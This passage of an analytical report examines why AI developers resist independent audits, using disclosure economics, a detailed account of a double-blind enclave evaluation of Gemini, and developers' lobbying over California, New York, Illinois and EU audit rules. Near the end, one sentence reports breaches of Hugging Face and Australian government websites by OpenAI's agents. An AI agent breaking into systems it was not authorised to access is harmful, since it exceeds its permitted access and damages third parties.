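The evidence from redacted contracts is more mixed. Companies that sell shares in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may black out details that would help a competitor and that investors don't need. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that about 40% of firms going public redact at least one contract. These firms tend to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition,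 as one would expect if they had real secrets.

In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao, Kim and Su looked for a different motive. They used unusually heavy short selling (bets that a share price will fall) as a sign that managers were withholding bad news. Companies with heavy short selling filed more confidentiality requests in the following quarter, even after allowing for competition. The requests tended to precede poor results when short selling was high and good results when it was low. Some companies were evidently hiding bad news and others were protecting secrets, but both gave the SEC the same legal grounds.

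In 2019 a new rule let companies redact contracts without the SEC's advance approval. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often, perhaps because the paperwork had discouraged some legitimate requests. But insider trading after redacted filings also became more pronounced, which suggests that some of the hidden details mattered to investors. Companies' claims that information needs to be confidential are probably more reliable when an official checks them.

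Other researchers have studied a legal doctrine, adopted by some US state courts, that lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job in which she would inevitably reveal its trade secrets. Asian Scientist's *Deciding How Much To Disclose* explains that rivals who could no longer learn secrets by hiring people had to rely more on what a company published, so publishing became riskier. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) found that companies responded by revealing less about who their customers were. Because states adopted the doctrine at different times, a nationwide trend is unlikely to explain this change. This is good evidence that secrecy affects what companies publish, although letting an auditor look in private is a different decision.

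Companies with real secrets may also become more open about other things. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that firms that came to rely more on trade secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but voluntarily disclosed more information of other kinds. The leading AI developers' scores on the 2025 transparency index fit this pattern a little, since the developers were most open on topics where rivals had the least to learn. If a developer also withholds information that would be harmless to disclose, the need to protect secrets does not explain why.

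### How much silence a given cost produces

Suppose several developers know how safe their models are and can prove it for free, and customers pay more for a safer model. The developer with the safest model will publish its result. Customers will then think less of the developers that published nothing, so the second safest has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the least safe model is silent, and customers can infer that its model is the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Economists call the process unravelling, and Dranove and Jin (2010) review how it works in practice in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

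Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that companies with good enough news still disclose it, while the rest stay silent. A simple version of this model shows how one could measure the cost of secrecy. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, customers pay each developer an amount equal to the score they believe it has, and disclosure costs every developer the same amount, c.

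1. A developer with score q earns q − c if it discloses.
2. If every developer below some threshold t stays silent, customers value a silent developer at the average for that group, t/2.
3. The developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

When the total cost is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and 40% of developers stay silent. A developer with a score of 0.3 would earn 0.1 by disclosing and 0.2 by staying silent along with the others.

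Suppose new technology removes the cost of exposing secrets and leaves every other cost unchanged. If secrecy accounted for 0.15 of the 0.2, the remaining cost is 0.05 and only 10% stay silent. If secrecy accounted for 0.05, the remaining cost is 0.15 and 30% stay silent. Someone who knew none of these costs could work out the part due to secrecy by halving the fall in the share who stay silent. A fall of 30 percentage points implies 0.15, and a fall of 10 points implies 0.05.

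This works only when some developers were already disclosing. If c is above 0.5, nobody discloses. Suppose the total cost is 0.8, of which secrecy is 0.2. Removing the secrecy cost leaves 0.6, so everyone still stays silent. But if a new law later cut the other costs to 0.1, the earlier protection would matter, because 20% of developers would stay silent instead of the 60% who would without it.

There are also too few leading developers for percentages to mean much. With five companies, a fall from 40% to 30% in the share that stay silent would mean a change of only half a company. It makes more sense to count decisions, such as how many access requests a developer grants across all its models.

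### Why silence can be hard to interpret

Customers may not assume the worst about a silent company. Dranove and Jin describe a study of salad dressing, in which many makers of fattier dressings left the fat content off the label until US law required it. Sales of the fattiest dressings then fell significantly, so shoppers had not guessed how fatty they were. In the developer example, suppose that a quarter of customers think a silent developer is average, with a score of 0.5, and that the price reflects the average opinion. Then 20% of developers will stay silent even if disclosure is free. An observer who assumed that customers were alert would wrongly attribute this silence to a hidden disclosure cost of 0.1, when the cause is customers' inattention.

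A bigger difficulty is that an auditor usually needs the developer's agreement before anyone knows the result. Suppose the developer has no idea how it will score. If it agrees to an audit and to publication, it can expect 0.5 minus the cost. If it refuses, customers who know that it has no idea learn nothing from the refusal and still value it at 0.5. Even a tiny cost would then make it refuse. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, points out that companies often do better by committing to a policy in advance than by deciding once they have the news. With a cost of 0.2, a developer that waits for its result discloses 60% of the time and pays 0.12 on average, all of which it could save by committing to silence. AI developers usually have a partial idea of how they will score, because they run their own tests first. The better those tests predict the auditor's findings, the more suspicious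 a refusal is.

The cost of disclosure may also depend on the result being disclosed. A training method is worth about as much to a rival whether the model is safe or dangerous, but a bad result is much more useful to a plaintiff than a good one. Suppose that disclosure costs every developer 0.1 in lost secrecy and a further 0.2 × (1 − q) in liability, which is 0.2 for the worst score and nothing for a perfect one. About 43% of developers then stay silent, and removing the secrecy cost reduces that to about 29%. The simple test halves this fall of 14 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 0.07 for the secrecy cost instead of the true 0.1. The test therefore understates the secrecy cost when developers also fear lawsuits.

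Lawsuits can also push companies to disclose. Bao, Kim and Su found that the link between bad news and redaction was stronger where the risk of litigation was lower, presumably because investors can sue a company for hiding information. A limit on liability therefore removes a reason to avoid audits if it covers harm from dangers that an audit uncovered, but removes a reason to be candid if it covers concealment.

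Finally, a silent company may have nothing to disclose. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding bad news or has no news. Suppose disclosure is free but only half of the developers have tested their models. Customers can't judge silent developers too harshly, since many of them have no results. The developers that do have results will then hide any score below about 0.41. That threshold is almost the same as with a disclosure cost of 0.2, even though there is no secret to protect and an enclave would change nothing.

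This gives companies another reason not to look for problems, besides the fear of lawsuits. A duty to publish can discourage them further. Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. To tell the explanations apart, researchers therefore need to count the tests that developers run or allow, as well as the results they publish.

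### What each explanation predicts

Real events rarely change only one of a developer's reasons for resisting oversight. A developer might welcome an enclave that releases only a score because the enclave protects secrets, or because it keeps the evaluator away from embarrassing emails. Accepting the enclave would be better evidence that confidentiality is the real obstacle if the developer also let the evaluator choose the questions.

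Whether an AI developer lets evaluators publish their findings helps to show if it objects to outsiders seeing its systems or to being judged by them. Dranove and Jin report that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality scores through the national body that assessed them. Some had been assessed and then told the body to withhold their scores. The cost of assessment can't explain that, since they had already paid it. A developer that gives evaluators full access and then blocks their report is in a similar position, unless the report contains trade secrets. Its response to a proposal to publish everything except those secrets would show which objection it had.

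The table shows how each explanation predicts developers would respond to one change if everything else stayed the same. A developer can have several motives, so its actual response may combine the predictions in two or more rows.

| Main obstacle | Secrets are protected | Liability for findings is limited | Audits bind all rivals | The result may be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Many more developers agree to audits | Little change | Resistance continues, because a leak would still hurt | Little change if the auditor leaves out secrets |
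| Lawsuits and bad publicity | Little change | More agree, except those that mainly fear publicity | Resistance continues, though a bad result is less embarrassing if rivals have them too | Many more refuse |
| Influence over the rules | Little change | Little change | Resistance grows, because regulators can compare developers | More refuse, and many also refuse to report to regulators in confidence |
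| Release schedules | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls, at least to short tests | Little change if publication comes after the launch |
| Too few auditors | More offers of access, but few more good audits | Few more good audits | Longer queues or shallower audits | Little change at first, though new auditors can learn from the reports |

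## What tests that hide both the model and the questions have shown

OpenMined has helped run trials that come close to directly testing whether confidentiality is the real obstacle. They used secure enclaves to hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. The 2024 trial used public material in place of real secrets, while the 2026 trial used a commercial Google model and unpublished questions.

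### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first trial, which involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five questions from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. Transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*.

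The participants learned how the software worked, but they had nothing to lose if it failed. OpenMined acknowledges that the trial missed the "central milestone" of two organisations trusting an enclave with material they wanted to protect. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether Anthropic would have put one of its own models in the enclave.

### How the Gemini evaluation worked

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. Two outside evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test developed by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had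 processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report, Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to work together. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares the questions and the code that will analyse the answers.
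2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks for attestation of the software in the enclave and checks that it is the software they agreed on.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can share a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret material over an encrypted connection. It can black out parts of the code.
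6. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, along with signed evidence about the blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

The attestation in step 3 depends on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software. Changing even one character of the software changes the hash. The processor signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine processor. Each side includes a random number in its request, which prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old report. The software also has to block remote logins, or an administrator could change the code after both sides had checked it.

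Once the material is inside the enclave, the processor encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A technician at the data centre who removed the memory chips would find only scrambled data.

AVERI alone decrypted the answers to its questions and graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work.

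### How to approve code without reading it

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. For example, Google's code for running Gemini could send AVERI's questions back to Google. AVERI could rule this out by reading all the code, but then it might learn how Google built the model.

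Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into very small steps. The way a developer combines millions of steps may be a trade secret, but a single step, such as adding two numbers, is not. Public software libraries such as PyTorch already supply many of these steps. The two sides can therefore agree on a list of permitted steps, none of which can send data out of the enclave or save it where it could later get out. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out code uses only steps on the list.

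Suppose a developer blacks out 200 lines of code. The evaluator learns that every hidden line does arithmetic and that none contacts the internet, but not what the arithmetic is. That is enough for her to know that the hidden lines can't transmit her questions anywhere.

Evaluators can black out code too, for example to hide how they analyse answers. This is harder to make safe, because the evaluator has to get a result out of the enclave. She could in principle hide code that copied part of the weights and labelled it a score. The list of steps allowed in her code must therefore exclude any that could reveal the model. The developer could also limit the size of the result, since a single percentage can't hold much of a model. But then the evaluator couldn't take away full answers to read.

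### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

The Gemini evaluation did not fully follow this design. Google's code for running the model used some of the company's private software, and replacing it with public libraries would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or restrict all the code that handled its questions, and it went ahead knowing this.

AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system inside the enclave. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that turns the code into a working system. Ideally, an evaluator could also build her own copy and confirm that its fingerprint matched that of the copy in the enclave, but she can't do this with Google's system because each build requires private signing keys.

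The most serious weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are persuasive because cheating would normally require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This is probably true, since Google had little reason to sabotage its own demonstration, but AVERI's evidence for it came partly from Google.

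Using a different cloud provider would reduce this problem, and the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud. But Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre, and it might not trust encryption enough to do that. Because the weights stayed on Google's cloud, the Gemini evaluation was a weak test of whether an enclave could overcome the company's fear of theft.

Both sides would still have to trust the chip manufacturer under any of these arrangements. Some of the software built into the processor is not public, and the whole system fails if the chip's secret keys leak.

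### Costs and model size

Trask and colleagues report that the encryption itself adds less than 5% to the computing required. They take this figure from NVIDIA, which makes the processor, and did not measure it in the pilot. At that rate, encryption would add less than 50 cents an hour on a processor that rents for $10 an hour.

People's time costs much more than the encryption. Lawyers have to draw up agreements and engineers have to review the other side's code. Trask and colleagues regard this work as the main bottleneck, as it was in 2024. At $300 an hour, two hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as more than 1,000 hours of encryption. So the technology has not yet replaced the legal agreements that Beers and Toner considered too cumbersome for routine use. Standard contracts and software could spread the cost over many evaluations. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave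 will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser.

Larger models are technically harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a leading model with three terabytes of weights would need at least 38 of these processors. Trask and colleagues plan to try such clusters next. The 5% figure may not hold for them, because the processors would constantly have to exchange encrypted data.

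Hiding a model's weights also doesn't hide everything about it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in secure enclaves, points out that even the total size of the weights can be highly sensitive. For example, anyone who knows that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one 80-gigabyte processor can infer that it has at most about 80 billion weights, if each takes up one byte.

### Other ways to hide a model or a test

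Some methods are cheaper than an enclave but hide less. *Hashmarks* proposes publishing a test's questions along with scrambled versions of the correct answers. A developer scrambles its model's answer in the same way and checks whether the result matches the published version. This costs almost nothing and works for a model of any size. But the developer can read every question, and the method suits only questions with one exact answer.

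The US standards agency NIST runs a programme that tests volunteers' models in a sealed-off environment, starting with tasks such as image analysis. NIST keeps the test data from the models' makers, so nobody needs to approve hidden code. A company with a billion-dollar model might be less willing than these volunteers to rely on a government laboratory's security.

Enclaves can also help after an audit. A developer could pass with one model and then give customers another. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes using attestation to let customers verify that the model they are using passed the audit. Their 2025 prototype used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so, like the GPT-2 trial, it did not protect a real secret.

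Zero-knowledge proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer, but they require far more computing. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) used them to audit simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are much smaller than commercial chatbots. That year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion weights had run correctly. An ordinary run takes seconds at most. If each of 1,000 test questions needed a 15-minute proof, a single machine would take more than ten days.

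The developer also normally sees the evaluator's questions, because it has to run the model to produce the proof. Enclaves are currently more practical for a test that hides both the model and the questions, though they require more trust.

### What Google's participation shows about willingness

Google put a commercial model in the enclave, and MLCommons and Singapore's institute added unpublished questions. This is good evidence that double-blind testing is feasible for a small model, but much weaker evidence about why developers resist oversight.

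Google was already selling access to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so AVERI could have signed up as an ordinary customer and asked the same questions without access to the weights. The enclave added protection for the questions, which is the evaluator's half of the mutual privacy problem, but it didn't let AVERI examine the model more deeply. Tlaie and Farrell warn that testing limited to questions and answers can hide how a model produces its outputs and where it is vulnerable. An evaluator could in principle use an enclave to study a model's activations. If one asked to do so, the developer's response would be better evidence of whether secrecy was the obstacle.

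A developer that cared only about its release schedule or its reputation could also have agreed to the test that Google accepted. The model had been generally available for about a year, so the test did not delay a launch. AVERI reported its findings in confidence, so there was little risk of bad publicity. Google also had a commercial reason to take part, since it sells the cloud service that hosted the enclave. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

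The parties published no safety score for the model. A single percentage would have revealed neither the weights nor the questions, so the need to protect them can't explain why the score was withheld. The reason may be innocent, such as a sample too small to support a public score. MLCommons cautions that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe, and that results can vary considerably with the choice of questions.

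MLCommons' MedPerf platform has also used this approach, evaluating encrypted medical imaging models inside the same Google service. But no other leading AI developer appears to have announced a double-blind evaluation in the first few months after Google's. Because each test requires so much legal work, that is too short a time to count against the secrecy explanation. AVERI also did not set out to make such tests routine. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the goal of its pilot projects as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

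A clearer test would be to ask Google to allow the same kind of evaluation on a leading model before its release, once enclaves can hold a model that large. The enclave would protect that model's weights as well as it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. If Google refused, it would probably be worried about something other than theft, such as a delayed launch or outsiders learning early what the model could do.

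## What developers said about proposed audit laws

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union considered requiring outside audits or evaluations of advanced AI models. Developers and their trade associations wrote to them, usually to object. Their stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, but the bills had many clauses and were rewritten several times, so we can also look at which clauses developers opposed and how they responded to changes. A developer that mainly feared for its secrets should have objected to the clauses that exposed them, and objected less once legislators added protection.

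### How the audit clauses changed

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing disasters such as a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage.

Under the early June draft, the state would only have set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed making audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

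Both houses passed a different version in late August. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have started audits two years earlier, in January 2026, but would no longer have required developers to get a certificate before release. Each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and provide the unredacted material the auditor needed. The auditor's signed report would have listed any breaches of the law and assessed the developer's internal controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that a model's size alone was a poor guide to whether it was dangerous.

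| Measure | Outside check first proposed | Final text | When the clause changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Optional accreditation of auditors | Annual independent audit from 2026 (vetoed) | Compulsory from June 2024; start date moved from 2028 to 2026 by late August |
| New York RAISE Act | Annual independent audit | No audit | Before the legislature passed it in June 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Annual independent audit from 2030 | No audit; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | September 2025 |
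| EU code of practice | Outside assessment of severe risks and the precautions against them | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions | Between the drafts of early 2025 and the final text in July |

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The July draft required annual audits, but he removed that requirement in early September. A developer now has to publish how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, so it can comply by reporting that none did.

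New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause even sooner. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared four state bills that September and found that only those from Illinois and Michigan still required an annual outside audit.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code excuses a developer from outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The drafters evidently took the shortage of evaluators seriously, but a developer might also fail to find one because it set unattractive terms.

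These final texts leave developers a good deal of discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company meets both SB 53 and the EU code. It lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the additional evidence OpenAI may use to confirm its own test results. When OpenAI decides that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, it takes recommendations from external experts "as available and appropriate".

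### The case against SB 1047

Most opponents attacked the bill as a whole. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta's claim that it would deter innovation. More than 130 start-up founders joined the investor Y Combinator in complaining about its vague language. These objections are too general to show what the companies thought of auditors.

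OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. If he was right, OpenAI did not argue that auditors would endanger its secrets, even though it had an obvious opportunity to do so.

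CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, had made the federal argument for a business coalition in March, when audits were still optional. The later audit requirement therefore cannot explain why the coalition first opposed the bill.

Trade associations also objected to liability. On 23 August a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained of "untenable liability risks". Its main example was that a developer could be liable if someone else fine-tuned its model (trained it further on new data) and used it to cause harm. This risk matters most to companies such as Meta that publish model weights, because they cannot control how others use them.

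The coalition exaggerated when it wrote that developers would be liable for "any potential harm". By then the bill covered only disasters that a model had caused or materially enabled, and anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning became responsible for the result. But people can change a model's behaviour for far less. In June the Assembly committee had noted OpenAI's statement that a model starts to behave differently after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples. The committee also doubted whether the original developer could guarantee the safety of a fine-tuned model. The liability objection was therefore serious, but it had little to do with audits.

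NetChoice (2024), another trade association, went further and called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. A company that believed this would see little point in paying for an audit, however well the auditor kept the company's secrets.

Meta's objection bears more directly on auditing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's Rob Sherman complained that developers would have to meet "standards that don't exist". A lack of standards would be a good reason to delay compulsory audits, but a much weaker reason to keep outsiders from testing models, since researchers use tests to find out what the standards should be.

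### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic is the most informative case because it proposed detailed amendments and then responded to the revised bill. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It did not mention audits, although the committee had made them compulsory a month earlier. It even asked legislators to fix wording that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model before the developer had tested it.

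Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue a developer for an inadequate safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building advanced models might be wrong about which precautions worked. It wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and courts to consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it was liable for a catastrophe.

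This preference for liability fits poorly with the view that developers resist oversight because they fear lawsuits, but liability might still have been cheaper for them than fines. If breaking a rule had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a court would certainly make the developer pay, the expected cost would be $1 million. Under the June draft, the state could fine a first offender up to 10% of what the model cost to develop, excluding labour, or up to $10 million for a $100 million model. A developer that expected the maximum fine would therefore expect to pay less under liability.

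In mid-August Wiener gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped the proposed agency and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but they made the audit clause stricter. The state would issue binding rules for auditors, the attorney general could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misled readers, and developers would have to publish redacted audit reports.

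Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic had become more favorable to the bill while the audit clause grew stricter, so audits were probably not its main objection to the earlier draft.

Anthropic's one complaint about the audits was that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" and that the state would tell them how to conduct their audits. It worried that officials could use these powers to bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred, and that a badly run system would distract auditors from the most important safety questions. It added that a well-run system could produce clear standards and a good supply of audits.

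Anthropic did not object to auditors seeing confidential material, although Calvin had said that audits would help ensure that companies used redactions properly. Auditors would struggle to check that without reading the redacted text. Anthropic had raised confidentiality in July, when it warned that the bill's broad whistleblower protections could encourage "spurious" complaints that leaked its intellectual property, so it apparently saw employees as a greater risk than auditors.

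Anthropic's complaint fits the view that auditing standards were immature. It also fits the view that developers want influence over the rules, since Anthropic wanted companies rather than officials to decide what a protocol should contain. Anthropic said this was because companies were better placed than most others to discover which precautions worked. That was probably true in 2024, but companies would keep this advantage for longer if outsiders never got the chance to learn what works.

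The trade associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. In a September letter asking Newsom to veto it, CCIA (2024) and its allies wrote that most of their core concerns remained, and they again raised liability first.

### When developers cited trade secrets

Developers emphasized secrecy more in Europe. On 30 July 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that the company would sign the EU code but remained worried about it. He listed three features that could slow AI in Europe: departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and "requirements that expose trade secrets".

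Walker did not say which requirements he meant. The code asks developers to document a model's design and training data for regulators, and to give outside evaluators enough access and information to test for severe risks. Either requirement could expose secrets. Google gave a similar reason for leaving its computing power out of the 2025 transparency index.

CCIA's European office was more specific in March 2025, when it commented on the code's third draft. It warned that the copyright and transparency rules threatened trade secrets. It also objected to outside risk assessments, but on the grounds that they were burdensome. Its concern about secrecy was evidently with documents rather than evaluators. Google is a member, although it may not have agreed with all of the comments.

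The secrecy argument can also apply to safety work. Hattingh, a legal scholar at Yale, points out that even a company's attempt to develop a particular ability can be a trade secret. He gives the example of an efficient new safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. A developer might then have a legitimate reason to black out the whole test in its public report, even though readers would need it to judge the risk. This is a strong argument against publishing every detail, but a weaker one against showing the test to an auditor in confidence.

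OpenAI already allows some confidential checks of this kind. According to its framework, SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, support its security programme. The controls are themselves sensitive because they protect assets that include model weights, but the accountants don't need to run the model or read its training data. They also work to a long-established standard, and business customers commonly ask for the result, which gives the company a commercial reason to cooperate.

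Developers in the United States may have said little about secrecy because legislators had already dealt with much of the problem, not because they were unconcerned. SB 1047 let them redact trade secrets from the published audit report and exempted the attorney general's copy from public-records requests. All four state bills that Hattingh compared let developers redact trade secrets from their safety protocols, and none gave the state a procedure to contest a redaction. OpenAI and the trade associations opposed SB 1047 despite its protections. But redaction can't stop an auditor from leaking what she saw, so the bill did not fully test what developers would accept if their secrets were safe.

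### Objections to the later laws

The argument in 2025 was more about overlapping rules. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Both routes could involve outside testing, so OpenAI was mainly objecting to doing similar work several times. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, a few days after Wiener removed the audit clause. It had accepted a stricter clause the year before, so the removal may not be why it endorsed the bill.

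In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark objected that New York's RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies by imposing fines of millions of dollars for minor technical breaches. By then the bill no longer contained its audit clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act but continued to ask for federal rules.

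Meta refused to sign the EU code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not single out the external testing requirement, but he may have had it partly in mind, since the code normally requires some external testing, while the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing.

The table sorts these objections by their stated ground. It separates those that clearly concern outside audits or evaluations from the rest.

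| Ground | Against outside audits or evaluations | Against other clauses or the whole measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets or security | None clearly, though Google's complaint about the EU code may include them | Anthropic on SB 1047's whistleblower clause; CCIA's European office on the EU code's copyright and transparency rules |
| Liability | Anthropic on auditors judging "reasonable care" in SB 1047 | CCIA and CalChamber on harm done by other people with a developer's model; Clark on fines in the RAISE Act |
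| Cost and delay | CCIA's European office on outside risk assessments | Google on slower approvals in the EU; Anthropic on reporting incidents within 72 hours in SB 1047 |
| Immature standards or too few auditors | Anthropic on binding state rules for auditors in SB 1047 | Meta on missing standards and Anthropic on untested precautions in SB 1047 |
| Federal or EU competence | None | OpenAI and CalChamber on SB 1047; OpenAI on overlap with SB 53; Meta on the EU code exceeding the AI Act |
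| Harm to innovation | None | Google, Meta, OpenAI and start-up founders on SB 1047; Google on the EU code |

The middle column is nearly empty, and none of its entries is clearly about secrecy. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that confidentiality was the main obstacle to these laws. A company trying to defeat an entire bill has little reason to criticise one clause, and arguing against independent auditors can make it look like it has something to hide. Legislators in New York and California also dropped their audit clauses after partly private negotiations, where a developer could have asked for this without giving its reason in a public letter.

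### Why support grew in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which would require annual independent audits from 2028. This was a small change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had described outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable while the technology changed quickly. It was a bigger one for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 that year, arguing that regulation should be federal.

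Better protection for secrets is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 even though the bill protected them. Privacy technology hadn't made much difference by then either, because Google's double-blind evaluation took place only in August 2026.

Developers may have liked that the duty would bind their rivals. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that some companies had no safety protocol and that others were vague about theirs. A company that already follows a careful protocol gains when its competitors have to pay for one too. But SB 1047 would also have bound every developer of a sufficiently expensive model, so this advantage alone can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind.

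The extra cost had fallen, however. By 2026 OpenAI was already writing one safety framework to satisfy both California and the EU, so an auditor would largely be checking work that OpenAI had to do anyway. Illinois had also proposed a narrower audit. Hattingh reports that under the state's 2025 bill, an auditor would mainly have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. SB 1047 would also have required the auditor to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer can much more easily accept an audit against a standard it wrote itself, and failing that audit would be weaker evidence of negligence. Lower costs and narrower audits explain OpenAI's change of position better than secrecy does, though OpenAI may also have concluded that some states would pass laws regardless of what it said.

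That year's incidents probably came too late to explain both companies' support for SB 315, the Illinois bill. Goyal and colleagues write that calls for better independent oversight followed a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots and the breaches of Hugging Face and Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents. The Hugging Face breach happened in mid-July. California's legislative committees normally finish hearing bills by early July, and one of them had already recorded the companies' support for SB 315 in its analysis of SB 813, California's voluntary scheme.

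The incidents could have influenced both companies' later support for AB 1405, California's bill to create a registry of AI auditors, but that support committed them to little. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill's rules as covering only audits that another state law requires, and SB 53 requires none.

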